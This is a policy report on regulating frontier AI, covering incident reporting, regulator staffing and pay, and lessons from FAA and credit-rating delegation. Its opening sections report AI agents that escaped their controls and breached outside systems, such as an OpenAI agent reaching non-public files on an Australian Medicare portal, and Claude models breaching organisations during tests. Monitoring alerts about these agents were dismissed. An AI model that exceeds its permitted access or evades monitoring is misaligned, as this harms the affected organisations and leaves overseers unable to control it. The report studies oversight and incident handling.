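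Anthropic's cases came to light because of OpenAI's. Anthropic's head of safeguards told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had been investigating since the Hugging Face hack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that the tests dated back to April. As with the United crew in 1974, an earlier warning might have helped another company. If OpenAI had told other developers in May or June that its agents were getting out, Anthropic might have checked its own tests sooner.

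In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed non-public files on a portal for Medicare statistics. The government's systems did not detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August while reviewing old activity, then waited about four weeks before emailing a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach might have gone unnoticed without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

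A legal reporting deadline would have helped less than the outcry suggests. If OpenAI had had to report within 15 days of discovery, it would have told the government around the end of August, about 11 days earlier than it did. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, roughly 60 passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery would not shorten those 60 days, and it could discourage companies from searching their old records. Lawmakers would also need to require monitoring, as OpenAI has since proposed for SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

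Services Australia was also slow to act on the notice. Staff read the email on 11 September, but the agency did not alert the country's cyber-security agency until 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. NASA's analysts can recognise an urgent report because they know aviation. California's emergency officials will need someone who knows enough about AI to recognise when a short technical note about an AI agent is urgent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and co-authors, 2026) lists the method of sorting incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

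### How much to require

Voluntary disclosure has produced some detailed evidence. OpenAI's technical report gives the time of many of the agents' actions to the minute and describes the alerts that its staff misjudged. But a company that volunteers information also decides how much to disclose. METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that studied the agents' behaviour, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the trouble had begun in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local.

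Arnold and Llerena want laws to require reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards even when nobody has been hurt. They object that current laws require a report only if a model deceived its developer, when officials often need the report to find out whether it did. To limit the burden, they suggest a brief notice first and a full account later, with routine events combined into periodic reports.

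California's emergency office replies that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A small office that received every failed test would indeed struggle to find the serious ones. But NASA sorts far more reports, and a large volume is as much a reason to hire analysts as to keep the definition narrow. The companies no longer seem to be the main obstacle, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report. Australia's government has since agreed to consider such a duty, with fixed deadlines, and it plans to create an AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*.

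### Reading a rising count

A broader duty would sharply increase the number of reported incidents, whether or not safety changed. OpenAI's own review also pushed up the number of notices. On 25 September the company said it had notified dozens of outside organisations about its models' behaviour, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. By 6 October the figure was more than 100. The agents had not necessarily behaved worse in those 11 days, because OpenAI was searching old records and sending notices as it went. It said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search.

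Suppose reported incidents double from 10 to 20 in a year. The table shows three possible reasons.

| | First year | More harm per use | More use | Better detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent use (millions) | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Incidents reported | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reports per 100 million hours | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Share that outsiders found first | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

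*Invented numbers.*

The regulator cannot see the second row. If reports have also risen per hour of use, the share of incidents that outsiders found first can help the regulator tell whether harm has increased or detection has improved, because a developer that monitors its agents well should find more incidents before the victims do. But that share can also fall because victims have stopped noticing incidents. Outsiders found no part of the Medicare breach, but that was not a success for OpenAI's monitoring.

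Comparing the two sets of discoveries also gives a rough estimate of how many incidents everyone missed. Biologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose a developer finds 30 incidents, outsiders independently find 10, and five are on both lists. The developer found half of the outsiders' incidents. If it also found half of all incidents, there were about 60 in total. The two lists contain 35 between them, so about 25 went unnoticed. This estimate is probably too low, because conspicuous incidents are likely to appear on both lists.

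Given the Medicare case, the most obvious measure is time to discovery, but it can mislead when a company starts looking harder for incidents. A developer that searches two years of old logs will find old incidents, which will raise its average time to discovery even though the regulator should welcome the search. Officials can reduce this problem by grouping incidents by the month they happened and calculating the share that the developer found within, say, a week. Recent months will still look too good until incidents discovered late are counted.

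Regulators should also count repeat causes, meaning incidents that exploit a weakness the developer already knew about. At OpenAI, agents misused the same software store in May, June and July. The company closed the hole it had found in early July, and the agents used a different one in the same software three days after the alert. Whether that counts as a repeat depends on how broadly an official defines the cause. An official who recorded each flaw separately would see several new problems, each promptly fixed. An experienced engineer would more likely record one cause, a shared service that gave agents a path to the internet, and ask why it was still running on 8 July.

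## Staffing figures, pay and the skills regulators need

An engineer who can trace three software flaws to one recurring cause may not know how to write a rule against it or how to calculate whether the rule worked. Few people can do all three, so a regulator's headcount means little without information about which tasks its staff can do.

### Skills for six tasks

A regulator of frontier AI has at least six tasks that need specialists.

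| Task | Main specialists | A question they would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a safety framework | Machine-learning engineers, domain scientists, lawyers | Would the planned tests reveal the danger? |
| Designing and running model tests | Machine-learning engineers, domain scientists, statisticians | Did the model get enough attempts? |
| Judging security | Security specialists | Could one employee copy the weights unnoticed? |
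| Investigating an incident | Investigators, security specialists | Which records are missing? |
| Measuring a rule's effects | Statisticians, economists | What would developers have done anyway? |
| Writing enforceable law | Lawyers, machine-learning engineers | Could a court tell whether a company complied? |

Even reading a document can take three kinds of specialist, because each could approve a passage and miss a problem that another would have seen. Suppose a framework commits a developer to stronger safeguards once a model gives novices "significant help" in making a pathogen. A lawyer would notice that a court would struggle to decide when help becomes significant. A biologist would check whether the tests cover the laboratory steps where novices usually fail, and a machine-learning engineer would ask whether the testers had switched off the model's filters.

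A statistician can save a testing team from wasted work, though the role is easy to overlook. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 20% of test runs and its successor does so in 30%. With 30 runs of each model, the regulator has only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance threshold. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 290 runs of each. Those runs would cost roughly $49,000 per model at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network.

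Security is a separate profession, and someone who can talk a chatbot out of its safeguards may know little about protecting a server from thieves. Lawyers need engineers' help when a rule contains a technical term. Even with a threshold as specific as 10^26 computing operations, an engineer would ask whether it includes the operations a developer uses to generate training data.

The AI Office is recruiting for most of these tasks. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a July call for staff, invites applications from technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The ten kinds of technology specialist include experts in machine learning, security, model evaluation, auditing, computing hardware and particular dangers such as biological weapons. They will build and run model tests, and investigate suspected breaches in teams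 with lawyers. The operations specialists will sort incoming messages and chase missed deadlines. Services Australia shows why this work matters. It took four days to pass on OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach because nobody did the work well.

Two of the six tasks get less attention in the call. None of the ten kinds of technology specialist specialises in reconstructing an incident from an AI agent's logs, although some security specialists could do it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* does seek researchers with this expertise, to develop "agentic controls and forensics" for systems more than a year away.

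The other neglected task is measuring the AI Act's effects, which the call does not list as a duty. The Office wants social scientists who can run experiments and analysts who can model how companies respond to regulation. They could measure the Act's effects, but they will probably spend their time on individual cases unless a manager assigns them this task.

### How many people each body has

Published figures for the AI Office run from about 35 to about 145, mainly because they count different groups of people. The largest figures cover the whole Office, whose work includes high-risk systems, prohibited practices and promoting AI in Europe. It had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By about June 2026 it had more than 140, as Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, in *40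 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

The smallest figures cover only the AI safety unit, known as A3, which supervises the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July Stan gave 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, retelling a Politico report, gave 37. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report of about 40 in late September. Vacancies or different ways of counting temporary staff could explain these small differences.

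A third count covers both the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance. Together they had 71 people at the start of August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, so the compliance unit had about 35. The July call offers about 40 more posts across both units during 2027, if the budget allows. That would bring the total to about 111 if the Commission filled every post and nobody left. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. That is close to both the current size of the safety unit and the number of posts planned for 2027, so the figure may refer to one of these rather than a further expansion.

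Critics want more staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200 people. In 2026, eight think tanks asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to a short Czech news item, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

A rough calculation shows why they are worried. About 10 companies received the Office's safety questions in August. If the safety unit's 36 people split their time equally among those companies and the six tasks, each task at each company would get 0.6 of a person. In practice, several tasks, such as writing law, serve all the companies at once, and some of the legal staff work in the other unit. But a single serious incident could occupy a large share of the specialists.

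| Body | Staff | Technical staff | Budget | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 (mid-2026) | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit; unknown elsewhere | €46.5 million at the start | $55,000–$120,000 (2025) |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 (August 2025) | About 90 | £100 million at the start | £65,000–£145,000 |
| CAISI (United States) | Unknown | Unknown | $10 million a year | Unknown |
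| California's three bodies | Unknown for AI | Unknown | Unknown for AI | Unknown |
| New York's two offices | Unknown; still hiring | Unknown | Fees from developers for one office | Unknown |

The UK institute has more people than the AI Office and a clearer technical core, which makes up 36% of its staff. It also started with more than twice as much money, according to Transformer, which took its budget figures from the Center for Future Generations. These were starting sums, not yearly budgets. At the exchange rate Transformer used, the institute's highest salary is about $196,000, roughly 60% above the top of the AI Office's range. The difference in take-home pay is smaller because EU staff pay very little tax.

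The American institute, CAISI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That implies a UK budget of about $80 million. The US government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told AP that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can no longer judge its technical work even from its results.

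California and New York do not appear to have published staff figures for their frontier AI work. On 17 November 2026 New York's Attorney General announced a unit to lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. It was still hiring lawyers later that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The unit is also supposed to supply technical expertise to the office's other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It will need engineers as well as lawyers for that, and the office's existing Bureau of Internet and Technology, which it will work with, may have some of them.

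### Why hiring is hard

No government can match what AI companies pay. Technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector. EU pay scales are rigid, so managers can do little to improve an offer.

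The UK institute adds a technical allowance to the civil-service salary. At the highest level, a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 add up to £145,000. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary alone, or about £21,600. The institute can therefore nearly double someone's pay without changing the ordinary salary scale or increasing its pension contribution.

Nationality and language rules shrink the pool of candidates. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, who must also know a second EU language well enough to do the job. Transformer reports that there is also informal pressure to balance hiring among the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that Europe has few technical AI experts and that many leave for the United States or choose cities other than Brussels.

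The UK institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, but everyone it appoints needs a basic security clearance, and it strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check. Peter Wallich, who used to advise the institute on AI risk, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that experts who have not lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified settings. For example, the institute could hire a foreign specialist in biological risks but be unable to include her in classified discussions of those risks.

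The AI Office also takes several months to hire someone, and candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Under the 2026 call, applicants register in a database, send a separate expression of interest, and may then be invited to a multiple-choice test and an interview. Passing does not guarantee a post. Senior posts have taken longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By August 2026 Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, had been appointed.

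British civil-service rules would have slowed hiring at the UK institute too. They normally require fair and open competition for each post, while AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after they apply. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees government hiring, can legally make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Commission gave the institute "Class Approvals" from 2024, which cover a type of role instead of a single appointment. These let the institute hire a small number of people quickly, as long as it put them through several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the appointments, raised the limit on hires as it gained confidence, and later offered the method to other organisations.

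These exceptions could let managers hire their friends, which open competition exists partly to prevent. The Commission publishes the senior exceptions it approves, which allows some outside scrutiny. Wallich pointed to a similar trade-off in recruitment that hides candidates' names. Hiding names protects applicants from bias but can make it harder to identify someone with a rare skill, perhaps because a specialist's reputation rests on published work.

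The UK institute's size may also be due to factors other than its pay and hiring rules. It had more money at the start, recruits in a city where many AI researchers already live, and offers research without a regulator's legal casework. The Commission's account of its pilot includes no figures on how well the people it admitted have performed. Both methods also bring people in for limited periods. The AI Office's contracts last one year at first and six at most, which may weaken the incentive Gailmard and Patty describe for acquiring expertise.

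### Whether better staffing leads to better decisions

Hiring 40 people is an output, and doesn't by itself show that a regulator makes better decisions. Most evidence on whether extra capacity has that effect comes from older agencies, and the best-known dispute is about American drug regulation. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and promised in return to decide on applications by fixed deadlines. In 2008 it aimed to decide 90% of new drug applications within 10 months. Deadlines limit the time staff can spend on each application, much as a shortage of staff would.

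In 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and his co-authors examined in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whether drugs approved just before a deadline turned out to be more dangerous. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received the FDA's strongest warning. The FDA pointed out mistakes in their data, and Carpenter issued corrected figures, as KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

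| | Approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures | 15% | 5% |
| Number of drugs (corrected) | 88 | 226 |

*Share of drugs with a severe safety problem, approved 1993–2005.*

Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, and said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. The corrections reduced the ratio between the two groups from almost 5:1 to 3:1. Chance alone would rarely produce the corrected gap, but it is based on only about 13 problem drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors matter.

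The bigger difficulty is that drugs approved near a deadline may differ from the others. Suppose deadlines do no harm, and that difficult drugs have a 20% chance of a later safety problem while simple ones have a 4% chance. Reviewers take longer over the difficult drugs, so these make up 60% of approvals near a deadline and 10% of the rest. Later safety problems would then affect 13.6% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 5.6% of the others, which is close to the gap Carpenter found.

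Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used more detailed data and found that decisions cluster just before deadlines. They again linked time pressure to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs. When they corrected for both, the link was no longer robust or statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so his side had an interest in the answer, but the objection is serious. The clustering suggests that deadlines change when officials decide, but whether they make the decisions worse is still disputed.

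Comparisons of agencies by headcount would be even harder to interpret. Governments often hire inspectors after a disaster, so large staffs would appear to go with more accidents. Extra staff also find more violations. If the AI Office's two units grew from 71 people to 111 and found 56% more breaches, developers' conduct might not have changed, because the number of staff would also have risen by 56%. A government that takes AI risk seriously may also pass stricter rules in the same year it hires more people, so a later improvement could be due to either.

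A regulator could test the value of expertise more directly by writing 20 fictional safety frameworks, planting 10 serious weaknesses in each, and randomly assigning half to teams of lawyers and half to teams that also include engineers. If the mixed teams found 70 of the 100 weaknesses in their documents and the lawyers found 40, the regulator would have good evidence that engineers improve this part of its work, but not that they make the public safer.

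Such an exercise would also measure readiness better than officials' self-ratings, since people who know little about a subject may not notice what they are missing. Few self-assessments are published. The head of New York City's consumer department was unusually frank when she told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI. Wallich told GovInsider that training he helped to develop at the UK institute had reached more than 400 civil servants. That is a sign of demand, but attendance does not show what the civil servants can now do.

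### Who brings evidence to officials

A regulator short of experts depends more on what outsiders send it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information that 10 US federal agencies had issued about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

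| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times |
| Civil society | 9.3 | About 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | About 5.6 times |
| Trade associations | 6.7 | About the same |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
| Individuals | 2.5 | About 0.6 times |

*The citation counts apply the study's ratios to its estimate for businesses.*

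Businesses cited mostly websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry captures regulators by supplying more technical information. They also see a conflict between companies' calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence those companies cite.

The study is a weaker test of Wagner's theory of information capture than it may appear. Wagner is concerned with the sheer volume of material, and comparing comments at equal length removes much of that volume. The researchers also left out reports attached as supplements, where companies might put their longest technical material. A company can also leave the sourced arguments to its trade association. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited 67% more sources than businesses did and relied heavily on law and government documents.

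Citation counts also don't show whether a source is sound or supports the claim. A developer's most valuable evidence may be its own unpublished test results, which it can leave out of a public comment. About one in five of the citations that the model identified did not match those marked by human readers.

Evidence in a comment does not necessarily change a rule either. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often discuss comments to defend themselves in court later. Tran and colleagues also cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

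Officials cannot rely on academic journals to have checked that data. About 42% of the research citations in the AI comments were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between organisations, no type of commenter used preprints significantly more than another. Many preprints are good, and in a fast-moving field they are often the only research available. But an official has to judge a preprint's methods without a reviewer's help, and the paper may have been written by the company that the rule would regulate.

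## Case histories of regulators that relied on outside experts

A regulator that cannot judge a company's evidence can let people outside the agency judge it, including the company's own engineers. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has delegated work to aircraft makers for more than 50 years, and flying has become extremely safe in that time. But two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the MAX without understanding the software that contributed to both crashes.

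### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

Before an airline can fly a new aircraft model, the manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must confirm that it does. Congress allows the FAA to delegate much of that confirmation. Under a programme created in 2005, authorised Boeing employees approve tests and safety analyses on the FAA's behalf. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own engineers, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

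The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, while the Boeing unit authorised to approve work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review's members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Only 24 of the 45 FAA staff were engineers. They had to approve the work the FAA hadn't delegated and also supervise Boeing's unit, across five families of aircraft, and some of them were new to the job.

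### What the FAA did not know

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both accident flights, the sensor in use gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On the first flight, it did so more than 20 times.

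Boeing originally designed MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 its managers approved a more powerful version that also worked at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the more powerful version until after the first crash.

Some of Boeing's authorised employees knew much more than the FAA did. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that four authorised employees knew of this test, but found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 one of them accepted a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because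 calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2015 another asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, but Boeing kept the design. FAA rules did not always require these employees to pass on what they knew.

The authorised employees also had reasons to keep quiet. In Boeing's 2016 survey of them, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that employees had to try to settle any doubts inside Boeing's unit before involving the FAA's experts.

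The FAA's engineers would have struggled to discover the danger of MCAS by reading Boeing's documents. Boeing had scattered its description of the system across several documents and had not updated some of them to cover the low-speed version. Important assumptions appeared only in internal Boeing papers, and the safety analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated that review too. The documents lacked the information the FAA needed to know that it should have kept the review.

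### What the inquiries concluded and what Congress changed

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded in October 2019 that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stays closely involved, but that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. Its members believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. They recommended more experienced engineers and more specialists in how people interact with machines. The FAA had very few of these specialists on its certification staff.

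In a harsher report in September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the delegation excessive and described the FAA as captured by industry. They also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Hiring more experts would not have solved that problem. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The Committee concluded that the regulations were inadequate, because two compliant aircraft had crashed within five months.

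A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more favourable in January 2020. It judged the certification system effective and recommended improving it rather than ending delegation. In February 2021, the department's inspector general found that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

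To evaluate the redesigned software, the FAA brought in experts of a different kind. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes an independent team of specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing. Congress reformed certification more broadly with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which had support from both parties. The Act kept delegation but changed its terms:

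- manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command;
- the FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf;
- manufacturers must not interfere with those employees' work for the FAA;
- the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates certain decisions on critical new features.

These changes address the failures the inquiries found, but too few new airliners are certified for anyone to know yet whether the changes prevent crashes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts. That failure was in manufacturing rather than design approval, so it is little evidence for or against the reform.

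### The case for delegation

Delegation is common around the world, and the system that produced the MAX had an excellent safety record. U.S. airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while making more than 10 million flights a year. This record somewhat overstates the FAA's performance, because it excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. But the worldwide rate was also low, at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

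Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation and doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He had an interest in defending the system, and few critics wanted to abolish it. His figures imply $180,000 per employee, so doubling the number of engineers in the FAA's Boeing office from 24 to 48 would have cost about $4.3 million.

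Delegation can also give a regulator better judgement than it could hire. Three years before the first crash, a Boeing employee who was acting for the FAA and knew the aircraft in detail raised the problem of the single sensor. Delegation still failed, because the employee's question didn't reach an official with the power to insist on an answer.

### When the seller pays for the rating

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were not independent of the banks that sold mortgage bonds, even though they were separate companies. The banks chose and paid the agencies, and could take their business to whichever one offered the best rating. American regulators still relied on ratings, for instance when deciding how much capital a bank needed.

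The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the securities that received that rating that year. The fact that issuers paid for the ratings may not fully explain these errors, because the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

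Better evidence comes from bond ratings in the 1970s. Early in the decade, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher until Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974. Standard & Poor's then raised its ratings, and the difference disappeared. Like the Gujarat auditor trial, this suggests that raters and auditors are more lenient when the company they assess pays them.

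In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove their reliance on credit ratings from their rules, but issuers still pay for most ratings.

### Who checks frontier developers

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes external auditors, who are hired by the organisation they audit, from third-party auditors, who are not. By that definition, most of the new arrangements for frontier AI use external auditors.

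Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a similar nationwide requirement, under which each developer would hire its own auditor. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the auditor would test whether a developer follows its own framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. A developer that follows a weak framework could therefore pass every year.

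The original version of California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's Attorney General license private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers with certified models gain some protection from lawsuits. A separate bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register makes auditors easier to trace but doesn't prove that they are competent.

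At the White House in September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, AP reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could see failed tests and question engineers before a release, while a yearly auditor might arrive months after it. But a company that invites evaluators can restrict them, as OpenAI did with the two groups that studied the Hugging Face break-in.

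The European Union has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had held its first meeting by the start of August 2026, according to Politis. Under the AI Act, the panel advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission may appoint panel members to help evaluate a model. The panel has more members than the Office's safety unit, but they advise part-time and cannot replace permanent staff.

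| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Developer, apparently | Developer, apparently | Developer; access for others less clear | Apparently no specialist body |
| SB 813 (original version) | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer, probably | Licensed body, which reports yearly to the state | Attorney General |
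| White House accord | Company, apparently | Company, apparently | Company and its board | No body with legal power |
| Embedded evaluators | Company decides whom to admit | Unclear | Evaluators and company; others by agreement | No public body |
| EU scientific panel | Commission | Commission, or a member state that uses an expert | AI Office | Commission; experts declare their interests publicly |

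The experts on the European panel do not depend on developers for the work. They could still have conflicts of interest, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to. Public declarations reveal some of these ties.

Outside auditors need access as well as independence. Cen and Alur argue that they need at least "black-box" access, which lets them send a model any request and study its answers. Black-box access protects trade secrets and lets auditors use the same tests on different models, but auditors cannot use it to tell whether a developer follows good practice. An auditor with only black-box access to OpenAI's models could not have discovered that staff had dismissed a warning about escaping agents.

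### The argument for regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving private bodies a much larger role. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The government would supervise these regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve those outcomes.

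They argue that governments are too slow and lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. A private regulator could change its tests as soon as a new model made them obsolete, without waiting for a legislature. It could also pay higher salaries than a government can. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper or faster ways to reach the required level of safety, and a regulator licensed in several countries could spare developers from repeating the same tests in each one.

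Developers may prefer a lenient private regulator to an efficient one. In an invented example, a strict firm charges $5 million and delays a release by 30 days, while a lenient one charges $2 million and takes five days. If each day of delay costs the developer $1 million, the strict firm costs it $35 million and the lenient one $7 million. The government could re-check one in five of the lenient firm's approvals and fine the developer whenever it found a serious mistake. If half of those checks found serious mistakes, the developer would face a 10% chance of a fine. The fine would have to exceed $280 million to outweigh the $28 million the developer saves by choosing the lenient firm, far more than California's SB 53 allows for a violation.

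Hadfield and Clark propose that the government judge private regulators by results and remove the bad ones. This could work for common harms that officials can count, such as crashes of self-driving cars. Catastrophes from frontier AI are too rare for this, so the government would have to rely on proxies, which the firms would have a reason to game. To run this market, the government would also need to measure risk well, which is much of the problem it would be delegating.

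Another answer is to keep private firms but stop developers from choosing among them. The regulator could assign firms to developers by lottery and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial. This would preserve private salaries and specialist knowledge, but firms could no longer win customers by being lenient or faster. The regulator would have to reward good work itself, for example by giving more assignments to firms whose results held up when it re-checked them.

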